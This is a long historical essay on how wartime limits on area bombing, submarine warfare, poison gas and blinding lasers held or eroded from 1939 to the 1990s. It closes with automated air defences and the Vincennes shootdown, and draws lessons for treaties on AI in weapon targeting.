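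The assault on London also removed Britain's most practical reason for restraint. The British were already suffering the worst the German air force could do, so they had little more to fear from retaliation. The public was demanding punishment.

### What the Butt Report showed

British bombers could not survive by day against modern German fighters, and in April 1940 Bomber Command, the RAF's bomber force, had confined itself mainly to night raids. Its crews came back with encouraging accounts of their success. In the summer of 1941 David Bensusan-Butt, a civil servant in the War Cabinet Secretariat, compared 633 photographs from raids in June and July with the crews' claims. His findings, which he circulated on 18 August, covered only those aircraft that had supposedly attacked their target:

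| Where or when | Share of attacking aircraft that came within five miles of the target |
|---|---|
| All raids | 1 in 3 |
| French ports | 2 in 3 |
| Germany as a whole | 1 in 4 |
| The Ruhr | 1 in 10 |
| Nights with a full moon | 2 in 5 |
| Nights with a new moon | 1 in 15 |

A circle with a radius of five miles covers nearly 80 square miles, so even the successful crews might have hit nothing of military value. The report came as a "rude shock", according to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*.

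Britain's 1939 promise required crews to aim at particular military objectives, which they could not find in the dark. The historian Noble Frankland, whom Sallagar quotes, concluded that the only alternatives to bombing whole towns were daylight raids or no strategic bombing at all. In 1941, British leaders considered stopping the offensive. But bombing was their only immediate way to attack Germany, and it showed potential allies that Britain could still fight. They also feared that stopping would prolong the war.

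This is a strong but incomplete explanation for the bombing of whole towns. The RAF began choosing targets for their effect on the surrounding population in October 1940, ten months before Butt circulated his figures.

### From factories to homes

The steps are easiest to see in the successive British definitions of what crews could bomb, most of which Sallagar sets out:

| Date | Permitted targets | Reason or circumstances |
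|---|---|---|
| 2 September 1939 | Military objectives in the narrowest sense | Roosevelt's appeal, and fear of a German knockout blow |
| 15 May 1940 | Industry closely related to military establishments | Rotterdam and the crisis in France |
| 20 June 1940 | Industry with a looser military connection, and even forests | The defeat of France, which left Britain to fight on by blockade and bombing |
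| 30 October 1940 | Industry in large towns, where raids would most affect the residents | The bombing of London, and hopes of damaging German morale |
| 14 February 1942 | Cities themselves, with civilian morale as the main aim | Poor accuracy at night, and the claim that workers' morale was a military objective |

In October 1940, harm to civilians was officially still a by-product of attacks on industry, although a welcome one. By early 1942, crews considered a mission successful if it had destroyed much of a town, even if the factory was still standing. The Cabinet then approved a directive that made the main target "the morale of the enemy civil population", especially that of industrial workers. Sallagar calls this process "escalation by omission". Ministers had largely left the choice of targets to commanders, and in early 1942 many ministers still believed that Britain was bombing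 with precision. When they had to decide, they mostly approved what crews were already doing.

This is an unusually clear case of a shifting baseline. No step after May 1940 was large enough to force a debate about Britain's 1939 promise, but by February 1942 Britain was deliberately doing what it had promised not to do.

The new policy soon changed which cities the RAF attacked. Air Marshal Arthur Harris, the new head of Bomber Command, chose Lübeck for a raid on the night of 28 March 1942 because it was lightly defended and easy to find, and its old timbered houses would burn well. According to the official history of Canada's wartime air force, 234 aircraft destroyed 1,425 buildings and badly damaged 1,976 more. More than 90 percent of them were homes. The raid killed 312 people and left 15,000 homeless. In April, four raids on Rostock destroyed 70 percent of its old town, but the Heinkel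 aircraft works there was back to full production within three days.

Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, argued that "dehousing" German workers was worthwhile in itself. There was already good evidence against this. German raids on Hull and Birmingham had reduced those cities' production by no more than 5 percent, and an officer who at first thought the raids on Bristol showed that workers' morale was weak had admitted he was wrong. Harris and Charles Portal, the head of the RAF, preferred intelligence reports suggesting that German morale might crack.

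Other officials also objected, but the objections in the Government of Canada history are about effectiveness. Two leading scientists wanted the bombers to do more against submarines. John Slessor, a senior RAF officer who had never favoured area bombing, wanted more attacks on the German aircraft industry, even if this meant bombing the towns where its workers lived. By this point, few of the people choosing what to bomb seem to have treated the promise of 1939 as a reason to refuse a target.

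Most Britons did not know that the promise had lapsed. Wrage cites opinion surveys from as late as 1944 in which the great majority still believed the raids were aimed solely at military targets. Bombing also remained inaccurate after the policy changed. In a later raid on Berlin described by the Government of Canada, only five of 468 plotted photographs showed bombs within three miles of the aiming point.

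### The American case for precision

American bomber crews joined the campaign from Britain in 1942 with a different method, flying by day at high altitude and aiming at particular factories and railways. Goddard and Larkin (2023), in *'The most humane of all weapons'*, argue that such methods strengthened the norm against attacking civilians, whereas many scholars believe that air forces adopted them because the norm had grown stronger.

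They coded 79 articles and editorials from the *New York Times* and from law journals, covering 1922 to 1935, and found the moral arguments about bombing almost evenly divided. One camp condemned attacks on civilians. It included Army and Navy officers who did not want a powerful independent air force. Airpower enthusiasts such as General Billy Mitchell replied that such attacks would be humane because they would end wars quickly and spare soldiers another four years in the trenches.

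In the 1930s the Army's airmen acquired the B-17 bomber and the Norden bombsight, which promised accurate bombing from high altitude. Instructors at the Air Corps Tactical School in Alabama taught that attacks on oil plants, power grids and transport could cripple an enemy's economy. To defend this plan, they adopted their opponents' moral language. Some meant it, but others cared more about results. Harold George, one of the latter, told a federal commission in 1934 that military targets were superior because hitting them worked better, not because of "some precept of humanity".

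Goddard and Larkin argue that this ended the moral debate in America but changed what the norm required. An air force now counted as discriminating if it followed a precise procedure, even if the procedure killed many civilians. In 1941 one American commander calculated that hitting a canal lock nine times would take more than 120 bombers and over 1,000 bombs, nearly all of which would miss. Later, radar let crews bomb through cloud, but it worked best on large targets such as railway yards, which often lay next to housing.

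Realists, who explain military policy by power and interest, argue that airmen chose their method for its efficiency and that the moral language was decoration. Goddard and Larkin reply that the Americans suffered heavy losses for bombing by daylight. In one raid on Schweinfurt, 198 of their 291 bombers were shot down or damaged, and they lost 593 airmen. These losses show commitment to daylight bombing, but the airmen also believed that it would win the war. The commanders' private letters are better evidence of moral concern. In early 1945 General Ira Eaker opposed a plan for widespread attacks on German transport, partly because the Americans might later be condemned for bombing ordinary civilians.

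The argument fits Japan less well, because the Americans burned whole districts there while still using the language of precision bombing. The distinction between judging a procedure and judging the harm it does is still useful, including when officers approve targets that software has recommended.

### Hamburg, Dresden and Tokyo

Allied bombers burned much of Hamburg in July 1943 and of Dresden in February 1945. On the night of 9 March 1945, American bombers set fire to a large part of Tokyo. After Dresden, the US secretary of war, Henry Stimson, assured the public that the policy against "terror bombings" had not changed. After Tokyo, an air force spokesman denied that the policy of precision bombing had changed. President Harry Truman at first described Hiroshima as a Japanese army base.

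*The RAF Bombing Campaign in Germany* (Rahder, 1988) estimates that bombing killed 300,000 to 600,000 German civilians. Goddard and Larkin put the number killed in Germany at 600,000 or more, including tens of thousands in Hamburg and Dresden. They cite an official American survey that estimated 333,000 deaths in Japan, including about 100,000 in the single-night raid on Tokyo and 120,000 in the two atomic bombings. The Tokyo raid killed roughly a hundred times as many people as the raid on Rotterdam, which had helped persuade the British Cabinet that Germany was fighting without restraint.

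### The silence at Nuremberg

The judges at Nuremberg said almost nothing about bombing, though they had explained what the submarine rule required before declining to punish Dönitz for breaking it. Their charter listed the wanton destruction of cities as a war crime, but the prosecutors did not charge even Göring with bombing civilians. The court discussed Warsaw, Rotterdam and Coventry only as individual events.

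The Nuremberg court did not enforce the rule against bombing cities, and the reason was fairly plain. The chief American prosecutor, Robert Jackson, had warned Truman that the Allies had done some of the things for which they were prosecuting Germans. Telford Taylor, another prosecutor, later wrote that the bombing of cities and factories had become "a recognized part of modern warfare". Von Bernstorff and Mensching call the result "judicial desuetudo", the loss of a rule because a court that could have enforced it did not. Some post-war scholars concluded from the court's silence that such bombing had been lawful.

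Governments did not reopen the question of city bombing when they met in Geneva in 1949 to revise the laws of war. The British War Office told its representative that the new conventions must contain nothing that would restrict bombing. The final text protected hospitals everywhere, but otherwise it mostly covered civilians in enemy hands rather than those being bombed.

Conway-Lanz (2014) argues in *The Ethics of Bombing Civilians After World War II* that convicting Germans and Japanese of atrocities against civilians also put more pressure on Americans to distinguish their own conduct from such crimes. Both readings of the trials seem right. The trials strengthened the principle that armies must not attack civilians, but left air forces free to decide which attacks the principle covered.

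### Korea

The United States began the Korean War with tighter limits on bombing than it had at the end of the Second World War. On 29 June 1950, Washington authorised General Douglas MacArthur, who would command the UN forces, to strike air bases, depots, troop columns and "other such purely military targets" in North Korea. According to Conway-Lanz, this limit was mainly meant to avoid provoking the Soviet Union. In July the head of the bomber force, Emmett O'Donnell, proposed burning five industrial cities. MacArthur said he was not prepared to go that far yet, although he would accept civilian deaths from bombs that missed military targets.

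By early November UN troops were fighting Chinese soldiers. On 3 November the air commander, George Stratemeyer, asked for permission to burn Sinuiju, a border city of more than 60,000 people. MacArthur refused because he hoped to use its buildings, but he allowed Stratemeyer to burn another town, Kanggye, as a lesson to the enemy. By that evening he had changed his mind about Sinuiju. Two days later, Stratemeyer summarized his orders as making "every installation, facility, and village in North Korea" a military target. The only exceptions were hydroelectric plants and a city near the Soviet border. MacArthur had Stratemeyer add a sentence to the written order saying that these targets all had military potential.

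On 8 November bombers dropped 500 tons of incendiaries on Sinuiju and destroyed 60 percent of its built-up area. By the US Air Force's own assessment, 18 of North Korea's 22 major cities were at least half destroyed by the end of the war in 1953. Press officers avoided mentioning towns and instead reported attacks on "supply centers" and counted the "buildings" destroyed, more than 145,000 by the autumn of 1951. Ten of the twelve American newspapers that Conway-Lanz checked described Sinuiju as a supply base or something similar.

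Britain took almost two and a half years to move from a narrow definition of military targets to bombing cities themselves. The United States made the same move in Korea in about four months, with most of the change happening within three days. The Second World War had made this easier by providing the aircraft, the incendiary technique and a precedent, which O'Donnell invoked when he proposed to use the means that had brought Japan "to its knees". But MacArthur's first orders show that the limit on targets still applied despite the precedent, and that American leaders were holding the burning of cities in reserve.

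Conway-Lanz concludes that the norm survived in Korea because the generals never claimed a right to attack civilians, even in private. But the norm gave civilians very little protection. This looks like erosion by Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's test, at least in the United States, where few people called the burning of a town a breach. The Soviet Union and its allies did, but Americans dismissed this as propaganda.

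### Strategy as a rival explanation

This whole history can be explained without norm erosion, if governments spared cities while it suited them and bombed them when it no longer did. Wrage argues that moral principle, weak technology and political interest all favoured restraint until mid-1940, and that all three then turned against it. According to Baker's summary in *To Bomb or Not To Bomb* (2023), the political scientist Alexander Downes finds that states attack civilians when they are desperate to win and to reduce their own losses, or when they want to conquer territory. Legro, who compared limits on submarines, bombing and gas, puts more weight on the habits of each military service.

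Much of the evidence supports the strategic view. Every promise of September 1939 came with a condition, and British leaders were already talking about lifting the limits on bombing. Hitler attacked London for reasons that had little to do with precedent. In Korea the limits gave way when China intervened, as Downes would expect. Even Sallagar, who stresses the small steps, does not claim that British leaders would have refused to escalate if they had faced a clear decision at each stage.

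Strategy is a weaker explanation for why the British Cabinet made no explicit decision to attack civilian morale until crews were already doing it, or why American officers kept describing whole towns as military targets. Officials would not have needed to stretch the norm if it had meant nothing to them. Most plausibly, military pressure gave them the motive to escalate, and the gradual widening of "military target" let them do so without admitting that they had abandoned a promise. The erosion of the norm made the escalation easier and less noticeable, but there is little reason to think it was the cause.

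### The recovery of 1977

In 1957 the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed rules that would have banned area bombing, and governments responded with what Red Cross officials called a "crushing silence". The Vietnam War and the end of the European empires changed the politics. By the 1970s many newly independent states, some of which had recently been bombed, wanted stronger protection for civilians.

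The result was Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It forbids targeting civilians, and acts whose primary purpose is to spread terror among them. It also forbids treating separate military objectives in a city as a single target, as many wartime raids had done. Attacks on military objectives must follow the rule of proportionality.

von Bernstorff and Mensching regard the Protocol as a defeat. They argue that earlier drafts had ruled out attacks likely to kill civilians, whereas the Protocol lets a commander weigh expected deaths against military gain. Hungary's delegate had objected that the two could not be compared. The Nordic countries had proposed to allow such weighing only for civilians in the immediate vicinity of a target, but the great military powers opposed strict limits and the proposal failed.

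Whether the Protocol counts as a recovery therefore depends on the starting point. It is more permissive than the rules that jurists drafted in 1923, but no government adopted those. Article 25 was binding, but it allowed armies to bombard a defended town after a warning. The Protocol was a large improvement on British practice in 1942 and American practice in Korea, but it came 35 years after the directive that made civilian morale the main target.

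Practice also improved, partly because weapons became more accurate. During NATO's air campaign over Kosovo in 1999, military lawyers checked proposed targets against the laws of war, and Human Rights Watch counted about 500 civilian deaths in the whole campaign. Wrage sees this care as evidence that technology, interests and moral principle once again favoured restraint. Conway-Lanz is more cautious because the United States has not since fought an opponent that strained its forces as China did in 1950, so the narrower definition of a military target has not been tested under similar pressure.

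## Poison gas and blinding lasers: two limits that largely held

In the Second World War, Britain and Germany bombed each other's cities and sank merchant ships without warning, but they never used poison gas against each other. Both had prepared for a gas war and expected one. In 1995, governments banned lasers designed to blind people before any army had used them widely. Several armies used gas outside the European war, and the laser ban is narrow, but both limits held much better than the submarine rules.

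### The gas ban, 1899 to 1925

Governments first banned poison gas at The Hague in 1899, before they had it, when delegates agreed not to fire shells that spread asphyxiating gas. Price and Tannenwald report in *Norms and Deterrence* that the delegates accepted the ban largely because they thought it unimportant. The declaration applied only to wars among the states that had joined it, and it lapsed if any other state entered the fighting.

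On 22 April 1915, German troops near Ypres in Belgium opened cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas to the Allied trenches. Germany could claim that the declaration covered shells and not cylinders. It also argued that gas was no crueller than blowing soldiers apart with artillery, which challenged the reason for the ban. The Allies responded with their own gas, and soon both sides were firing the gas shells that the declaration plainly forbade.

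The ban's recovery owed a lot to luck. After the war, chemical companies in Britain and the United States wanted tariffs, and the armies' gas departments wanted to avoid closure. Both exaggerated the danger of future gas attacks. Opponents of gas repeated their predictions, so the lobbying ended up building support for a ban.

At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee of experts recommended treating gas like any other weapon and banning its use only against cities and other large groups of non-combatants. The US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed a total ban instead. Other delegates agreed, partly because they thought it only repeated earlier bans and partly because it would still let them prepare for gas warfare.

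The Washington treaty of 1922, which also contained the submarine rule, never came into force, but governments reused its clause on gas in the Geneva Protocol of 1925. Many reserved the right to retaliate with gas, so in practice the Protocol was a promise not to use it first. The US Senate did not approve the Protocol at the time. Senator David Reed complained that it would force Americans to blow up or bayonet enemies whom they could have blinded with gas "for an hour or so". Price and Tannenwald observe that hardly anyone defends gas as humane today, and take this as a sign that the norm against it has grown stronger.

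### Ethiopia and China

Italy had accepted the Protocol but used gas in Ethiopia in 1935–36. The Italians argued that Ethiopia had shown itself unworthy of the rank of a civilised nation. The League of Nations imposed limited economic sanctions over the invasion as a whole, then lifted them once Italy had won. Some observers concluded that gas would be routine in the next European war.

Japan, which had not ratified the Protocol, used gas in China. By 1942 the British had little doubt about this, according to Legro, but the army preferred to ignore it because a British reprisal might bring gas attacks on India. The British Chiefs of Staff still refused to accept the evidence in 1944, when India was no longer at risk. Similarly, when the War Office had heard earlier, in 1940, that Italy might use gas in Ethiopia again, it told its commander in the Middle East not to publicize any such use.

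The British stayed silent about the breach partly because they wanted to avoid a gas war, so their silence was not simply a sign of erosion, as silence about a breach often is. It still gave the victims no protection. Price and Tannenwald argue that many Europeans saw colonial wars as different from wars among industrial powers, which helps to explain both the gas attacks on Ethiopia and the restraint in Europe. On that view, the norm of the 1930s was strong but covered only some people.

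### Bari and other accidents with gas

Restraint in Europe held through several incidents. During the invasion of Poland in 1939, Polish defenders of a bridge at Jasło used mustard gas and killed several German soldiers. The German military assumed, correctly, that the Polish high command had not ordered the attack. General Franz Halder stopped the Foreign Ministry from using it for propaganda. In the summer of 1941, German commanders received five reports of Soviet gas attacks. Twelve German soldiers had mustard gas wounds, but the commanders decided the evidence was too weak to act on.

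The worst accident happened in December 1943, when German aircraft bombed the harbour of Bari in southern Italy. They hit an American supply ship, the John Harvey, which was carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs in case Germany used gas first. The gas spread through the harbour, where many sailors were in the water, and drifted over the town. Legro estimates that about 1,000 civilians were killed, in addition to soldiers, and attributes many of the deaths to the contaminated water and air.

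Either side could have used the disaster to justify escalation, the Allies by blaming a German gas attack and Germany by claiming that the Allies were about to launch one. Instead, the Allies covered it up. They censored mail from military bases and allowed medical reports to describe the wounds only in general terms. When the Allied chiefs of staff realised that the secret would come out, they prepared a statement that the Allies would not use gas unless the enemy did so first.

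Few people could learn from Bari at the time because of the cover-up, so it was a poor warning shot, even though it killed many people and left most of the world unharmed. The secrecy probably helped preserve the limit on gas, because public anger might have led to demands for revenge.

At Anzio, another Italian port, a German shell hit an Allied depot and sent a cloud of gas towards the German lines. The Allied commander quickly told his German counterpart that the release was an accident, and the German believed him. This story comes from a British wartime official, so it is less certain than the others. In April 1945 an accident at a German depot contaminated the surrounding 20 kilometres, again without leading to a gas war.

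The sinking of the Athenia and the stray bombs on London in August 1940 were accidents too, but people who wanted looser limits used them as arguments. Hitler sent the bomber crews who had bombed London to the infantry, while the captain who sank the Athenia was hardly punished.

### Legro's comparison of submarines, bombing and gas

The same governments were fighting the same war, so differences in what was at stake cannot explain why they kept one limit and broke two others. Legro (1997), in *Which Norms Matter?*, considers whether the strength of each norm can explain it. He measures strength in three ways. Specificity is how clearly a rule defines what it forbids. Durability is how long the rule has lasted and how well it has survived violations. Concordance is how widely governments accept it. The facts in 1939 were roughly these:

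| Limit | Specificity | Durability | Concordance | Outcome between Britain and Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine attacks on merchant ships | Detailed treaty text | Broken in the First World War, then restored | Main naval powers had all accepted it | Collapsed within about six weeks |
| Poison gas | Short, total ban on use in war | Collapsed in 1915; Italy and Japan broke it in the 1930s | United States and Japan had not ratified it | Held |
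| Bombing of civilians | No agreed definition of a military target | No specific treaty to test | Conditional promises only | Collapsed in 1940 |

The submarine rule collapsed first, although on these measures it should have lasted longest. Legro concludes that the measures predict poorly. He argues instead that military organisations keep limits on methods they do not want to use. Each service has beliefs about the right way to fight, which he calls its organisational culture. These beliefs determine which weapons it buys and trains with, and how it interprets the enemy's accidents.

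Neither the British nor the German army wanted to use gas. British officers remembered that in the First World War it had complicated the battlefield and let civilian chemists interfere in their work. The RAF saw some use for gas but did not want to give up space in its bombers for it. When British leaders considered using gas in 1944, the Chiefs of Staff, led by the RAF, opposed any cut in the bombers' loads of explosives and incendiaries. The German army planned to win by moving fast, and gas would have clogged its supply lines and slowed its troops.

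German submariners had trained to attack merchant ships, while the British navy regarded this as a method for weaker powers and trained its submarines to find warships. In the navy's first submarine accident of the war, one British submarine sank another, the Oxley. In December 1939 the British submarine Salmon found the German liner Bremen 2,000 yards away. Salmon's captain surfaced and ordered the liner to stop, as the rules required, but a German aircraft drove him off. The Bremen was carrying troops, so he could lawfully have sunk it.

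In his 1994 article, Legro compares theories of how accidents lead to escalation across seven British and German cases. His own theory fits all seven, while the idea that armed forces always push for escalation fits only three. This is impressive but not conclusive, because seven cases are few and historians can easily find a culture that matches what an organisation later did. The American order of December 1941 also fits his theory badly. Legro says the US Navy had neglected the submarine between the wars, yet it began unrestricted submarine warfare on the first day. A service can evidently change its mind quickly about a method it has neglected if the method suits the enemy it faces.

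### Deterrence, usefulness and a simple rule

Fear of retaliation contributed to the restraint. In 1942 Churchill promised Stalin that Britain would use gas against Germany if Germany used it against the Soviet Union. The British Chiefs of Staff were alarmed because they had no way to check a Soviet claim of a German gas attack and thought the promise might start a gas war.

But both sides also expected retaliation for bombing cities, and they bombed them anyway. Price and Tannenwald therefore think deterrence doesn't answer the main question, which is why people feared gas more than firebombs. They also point to the Pacific islands, where the Americans used flamethrowers instead of gas against Japanese soldiers in caves and tunnels. Gas would have been very effective there, and Price and Tannenwald say the Americans had no reason to fear retaliation in kind.

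Another possibility is that gas was not worth using. It depended on the weather, and troops could defend themselves against it better than against most other new weapons. The British still judged it "a potential weapon of great value" after tests in December 1939, and in 1944 planners thought it might help the Allies break through if their advance stalled. Gas seems to have been sometimes useful but rarely essential, so an army that gave it up lost much less than a submarine captain who followed the prize rules.

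Price and Tannenwald put more weight on the norm itself. Hughes's total ban set gas apart from every other weapon, so any use was an obvious breach. His experts had recommended much the same rule for gas as for bombing, and commanders could have stretched that rule as air forces stretched the term "military target". They could not stretch a total ban in this way, though in 1915 Germany had found a gap in an earlier ban that mentioned only shells.

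This explanation is partly compatible with Legro's. Price and Tannenwald argue that moral and legal opposition had kept armies from adopting gas as a standard weapon, which would help explain why they were unprepared to use it and did not much want to. Legro traces the same reluctance to the armies' habits and their experience in the First World War. These influences are hard to separate in the historical record because they all favored restraint. Most likely, the simple rule made the limit clear, and low demand and fear of retaliation made it easier to keep. There is much less evidence that the rule would have restrained an army that badly wanted to use gas and did not fear retaliation.

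### Iraq and Syria

Iraq was in roughly that position in the 1980s. It used gas against Iran and against its own Kurdish population, and denied it until the last year of the war. Its leaders then said they supported the general ban but had a right to defend their territory. In July 1988 the foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, told Europeans that they saw the issue differently because they lived on "a civilized continent".

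The UN Security Council condemned the use of chemical weapons but imposed no sanctions for it, so the norm was weakly enforced. But the written rule became much stricter within five years of the war. In 1993 governments opened for signature the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans making and owning chemical weapons as well as using them, and provides for inspections.

The response was stronger in August 2013, when an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed large numbers of people near Damascus. *The World's Red Line* (Price, 2013) describes it as the first major deadly chemical attack in a war for about 25 years. It brought the United States close to military action, which more than 100,000 deaths from other causes had not done. Syria denied responsibility, but under an American and Russian agreement it joined the Convention and gave up the stocks it had declared. Chemical attacks continued,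 including a sarin attack in 2017 that the United States answered with missile strikes.

So pressure removed most of a government's gas but did not stop it from using the rest. The denials are still some evidence that the norm survived. In an interview for BackStory's *Rules of Engagement*, Price says governments that used gas but would not admit it helped reinforce the idea that its use was abnormal.

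In a 2013 essay for Duck of Minerva, a blog on international politics, Price says he does not think dying from gas is necessarily worse than dying from other weapons. He still defends the taboo, but admits that singling out gas has helped to make "conventional" weapons seem normal. Similarly, if governments banned one type of autonomous weapon, people could come to see every other use of AI in targeting as acceptable.

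### How governments came to ban blinding lasers

Armies already used lasers to measure distances and guide weapons when some began to develop lasers that could destroy eyesight. Sweden first proposed a ban in 1973, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. It tried again with Switzerland at a Red Cross conference in 1986. In *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, Doswald-Beck (1996) recalls that a few governments objected because they wanted the weapons, and most others thought such weapons were science fiction. She was a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which led much of the campaign for a ban.

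The ICRC held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991. Opponents of a ban on blinding lasers argued that it was better to be blinded than killed. Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) replied that soldiers would probably shoot the people they had blinded, so the lasers would make killing easier. In 1994 the ICRC used the stigma against gas to create one against lasers, publishing a brochure whose cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War.

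Governments called the first review conference of the CCW mainly to deal with landmines, but Sweden persuaded the others to leave room for a new protocol. At a preparatory meeting in January 1995, 25 countries supported a ban on blinding lasers and only the United States opposed it outright.

That spring, the Chinese company Norinco displayed a "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair in the Philippines. According to its sales leaflet, one of the device's main uses was to injure an enemy's eyes. The US Army was preparing to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could burn a retina from 3,000 feet away. In May, Human Rights Watch published details of ten American laser programmes. In July, 51 members of Congress wrote to the secretary of defense, William Perry, in support of a ban.

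On 31 August the United States approved a contract for 50 prototypes of the rifle laser. The next day, Perry announced that the Defense Department prohibited lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness and would support negotiations to ban them. Delegates in Vienna were still negotiating the protocol when the US Army was ordered to stop the rifle laser programme. They adopted the protocol on 13 October.

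Doswald-Beck thinks the new products helped the campaign by showing indifferent governments that the danger was real and would spread. A sales leaflet had some of the effect that people often expect from a disaster. There were already a few possible victims. Ratnasabapathy (1995), in *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now*, describes an American soldier who was looking through a rangefinder during the 1991 Gulf War when a flash from an Iraqi bunker blinded him. But governments acted before any large group of veterans had come home blinded.

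### Why the military powers accepted the laser ban

The protocol places few demands on states. It forbids the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, but not their production, and it has no system of verification. Ten countries wanted to ban production, but four objected that this would require inspections and that there was no time to negotiate them. The protocol also covers only "unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye or an eye with glasses or contact lenses. Armies can still use lasers against optical equipment, and they do not breach the protocol if a rangefinder blinds someone by accident.

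Human Rights Watch objected to limiting the ban to unenhanced vision. A laser does not damage a soldier's binoculars, and the lenses concentrate its beam on the eye. Doswald-Beck argues that blinding a person through binoculars would be deliberate, so the exception for accidents could not excuse it. Human Rights Watch also suspected that Perry's policy would let every existing American programme continue. This was too pessimistic for at least the best-known system, the rifle laser, which was cancelled.

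Blinding lasers also had limited value. Human Rights Watch cites estimates that the United States had spent more than $400 million on them without fully fielding any. Guided weapons could already do much of the same work on a large battlefield. A later article in Duck of Minerva disagrees, saying that blinding lasers had "considerable military utility". The army's contract shows that some officers wanted them, but few seem to have thought they needed them, and cheap lasers used by an enemy would have threatened their own soldiers. The case fits Legro's theory fairly well, although political pressure was needed to overrule the part of the army that was buying the weapon.

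The ban on blinding lasers came into force in July 1998. In a press release reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998), the ICRC said that governments had not outlawed a weapon before its deployment since 1868, when they banned exploding bullets. This omits the 1899 gas declaration, which also preceded the weapon's deployment and failed within 16 years. An early ban can be easier to agree on because fewer armies depend on the weapon, but it may not last.

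### How far the laser ban resembles rules on AI

Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons often cite the laser protocol, as Human Rights Watch does in *Precedent for Preemption*, a memorandum to CCW delegates. An article in the law and national security publication Lawfare argues in reply that autonomous weapons have little in common with blinding lasers or other successfully banned weapons. It finds that bans are more likely to work if the weapon is ineffective or armies have another way to do the same job. In *How not to stop the killer robots*, Rosert and Sauer compare the campaign against autonomous weapons with the earlier ones against lasers and landmines, and judge its strategy "suboptimal".

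A similar ban is possible for AI, even though AI has many uses. Lasers had many uses too, and the negotiators protected rangefinders and target designators by banning one purpose instead of the technology. A treaty could forbid a particular use of AI, such as choosing people to attack without human approval, and still allow navigation and translation.

Violations of such a treaty would be harder to detect. Doctors can examine a burned retina or the blisters from mustard gas, but a missile leaves the same crater whether an officer studied the target for an hour or approved it in a few seconds. Inspectors could examine a drone and find nothing unusual, because its owner could install the forbidden software later. They would need records of how the system chose its targets and what the operator did, which armed forces have strong reasons to keep secret.

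The difference in military value is probably an even bigger obstacle. Armies could give up blinding lasers and still fight in much the same way, but many now expect AI to help them find targets faster than their enemies can. A rule that slowed them would handicap them in every engagement, much as the prize rules handicapped submarines. A ban on one clearly defined use would burden armies less than a general duty to keep meaningful control, but it would leave more of the targeting process unregulated.

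The negotiators of the laser protocol disagreed about the word "specifically". The French took it to mean that blinding had to be a weapon's only function, while the Americans thought it could be one of several. At the ICRC's urging, the delegates wrote the broader meaning into the text, so that an army could not escape the ban by adding a second use. Similar wording would be useful in a treaty on autonomous weapons, because it would cover a sentry gun that normally needs an operator's command to fire but has a setting that lets it fire without one.

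## Automated air defences and drone strikes, 1988 to 2020

Weapons that can fire without an operator's command are older than the debate about autonomous weapons. The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles close to a ship, entered service in 1980. Once its crew switches it to automatic, it can find, track and fire at targets by itself. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, argue that systems of this kind had weakened human control over the use of force long before current AI systems. Armed drones may have set a different precedent. A person still fired the missiles, but drones made it much easier for governments to kill chosen individuals far from any battlefield.

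### What the operator of an air defence system decides

In the Second World War, American naval gunners tracked enemy aircraft by hand, even when the gunsight calculated how far ahead to aim. Supersonic aircraft and missiles later left too little time for tracking by hand. In 1967 Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with low-flying missiles, and in the following years navies developed guns and missiles that could react automatically.

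A modern system first detects an object by radar and calculates its speed and course. It then checks whether the object is inside a zone where it may fire. Many systems also send a coded radio query, called IFF ("identification, friend or foe"), which friendly aircraft should answer automatically. If there are several threats, the computer ranks them. In manual mode, a person then authorises each launch. In automatic mode, the crew has in effect approved the launches in advance and can only stop them.

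Bode and Watts found reports that five short-range systems in automatic mode fire about six seconds after detecting a target. The longer-range Russian S-400 reportedly takes nine or ten seconds and can engage up to 36 targets at once. With so little time, the veto probably helps mainly when the operator already knows that something is wrong, for example because a friendly aircraft is due.

The two best-documented American systems differed in whether the crew or the computer identified aircraft. Aegis, which combines a warship's radars, computers and missiles, tracked aircraft but left the crew to work out what they were. Patriot, the US Army's ground-based missile system, classified them itself, so its crew had to judge whether the computer was right.

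### The Vincennes, 1988

In 1987 the US Navy began escorting oil tankers through the Persian Gulf during the war between Iran and Iraq. That May, an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The Stark's crew had watched the aircraft for an hour without firing. The navy then made clear to its commanders that they did not have to be shot at before they fired. This made the next disaster, the shooting down of an Iranian airliner by the US cruiser Vincennes in 1988, more likely.

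On 3 July 1988 the cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners shared with fighters. The crew labelled the airliner "unidentified assumed hostile". An operator then picked up a signal that Iranian F-14 fighters used, possibly from another aircraft near the airfield, and reported the airliner as an F-14. It did not answer radio warnings. The captain, Will Rogers, had less than five minutes to decide whether to fire, and in the last half-minute a crew member reported that the aircraft was descending, when it was actually climbing. Rogers fired, and all 290 people on board the airliner died.

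The main official account is the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). In his review of the findings, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that Aegis had "performed as designed" and collected accurate data. The investigators could not explain why the crew had misread the altitude. Bode and Watts point to a likely cause. Aegis had automatically given the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to an American aircraft landing on a carrier. Rogers did not know this, and anyone who looked up the old number would have seen an aircraft losing height.

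Crowe thought that neither mistake decided the outcome. He reasoned that even without the F-14 report, Rogers would have faced an unknown aircraft flying towards him from a military airfield in the middle of a battle, with no time to resolve the doubt. Crowe put the main responsibility on Iran. However, he had a personal stake in the findings. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that he had first told the public that the airliner was diving and outside its air corridor, and that the investigation contradicted him on both points.

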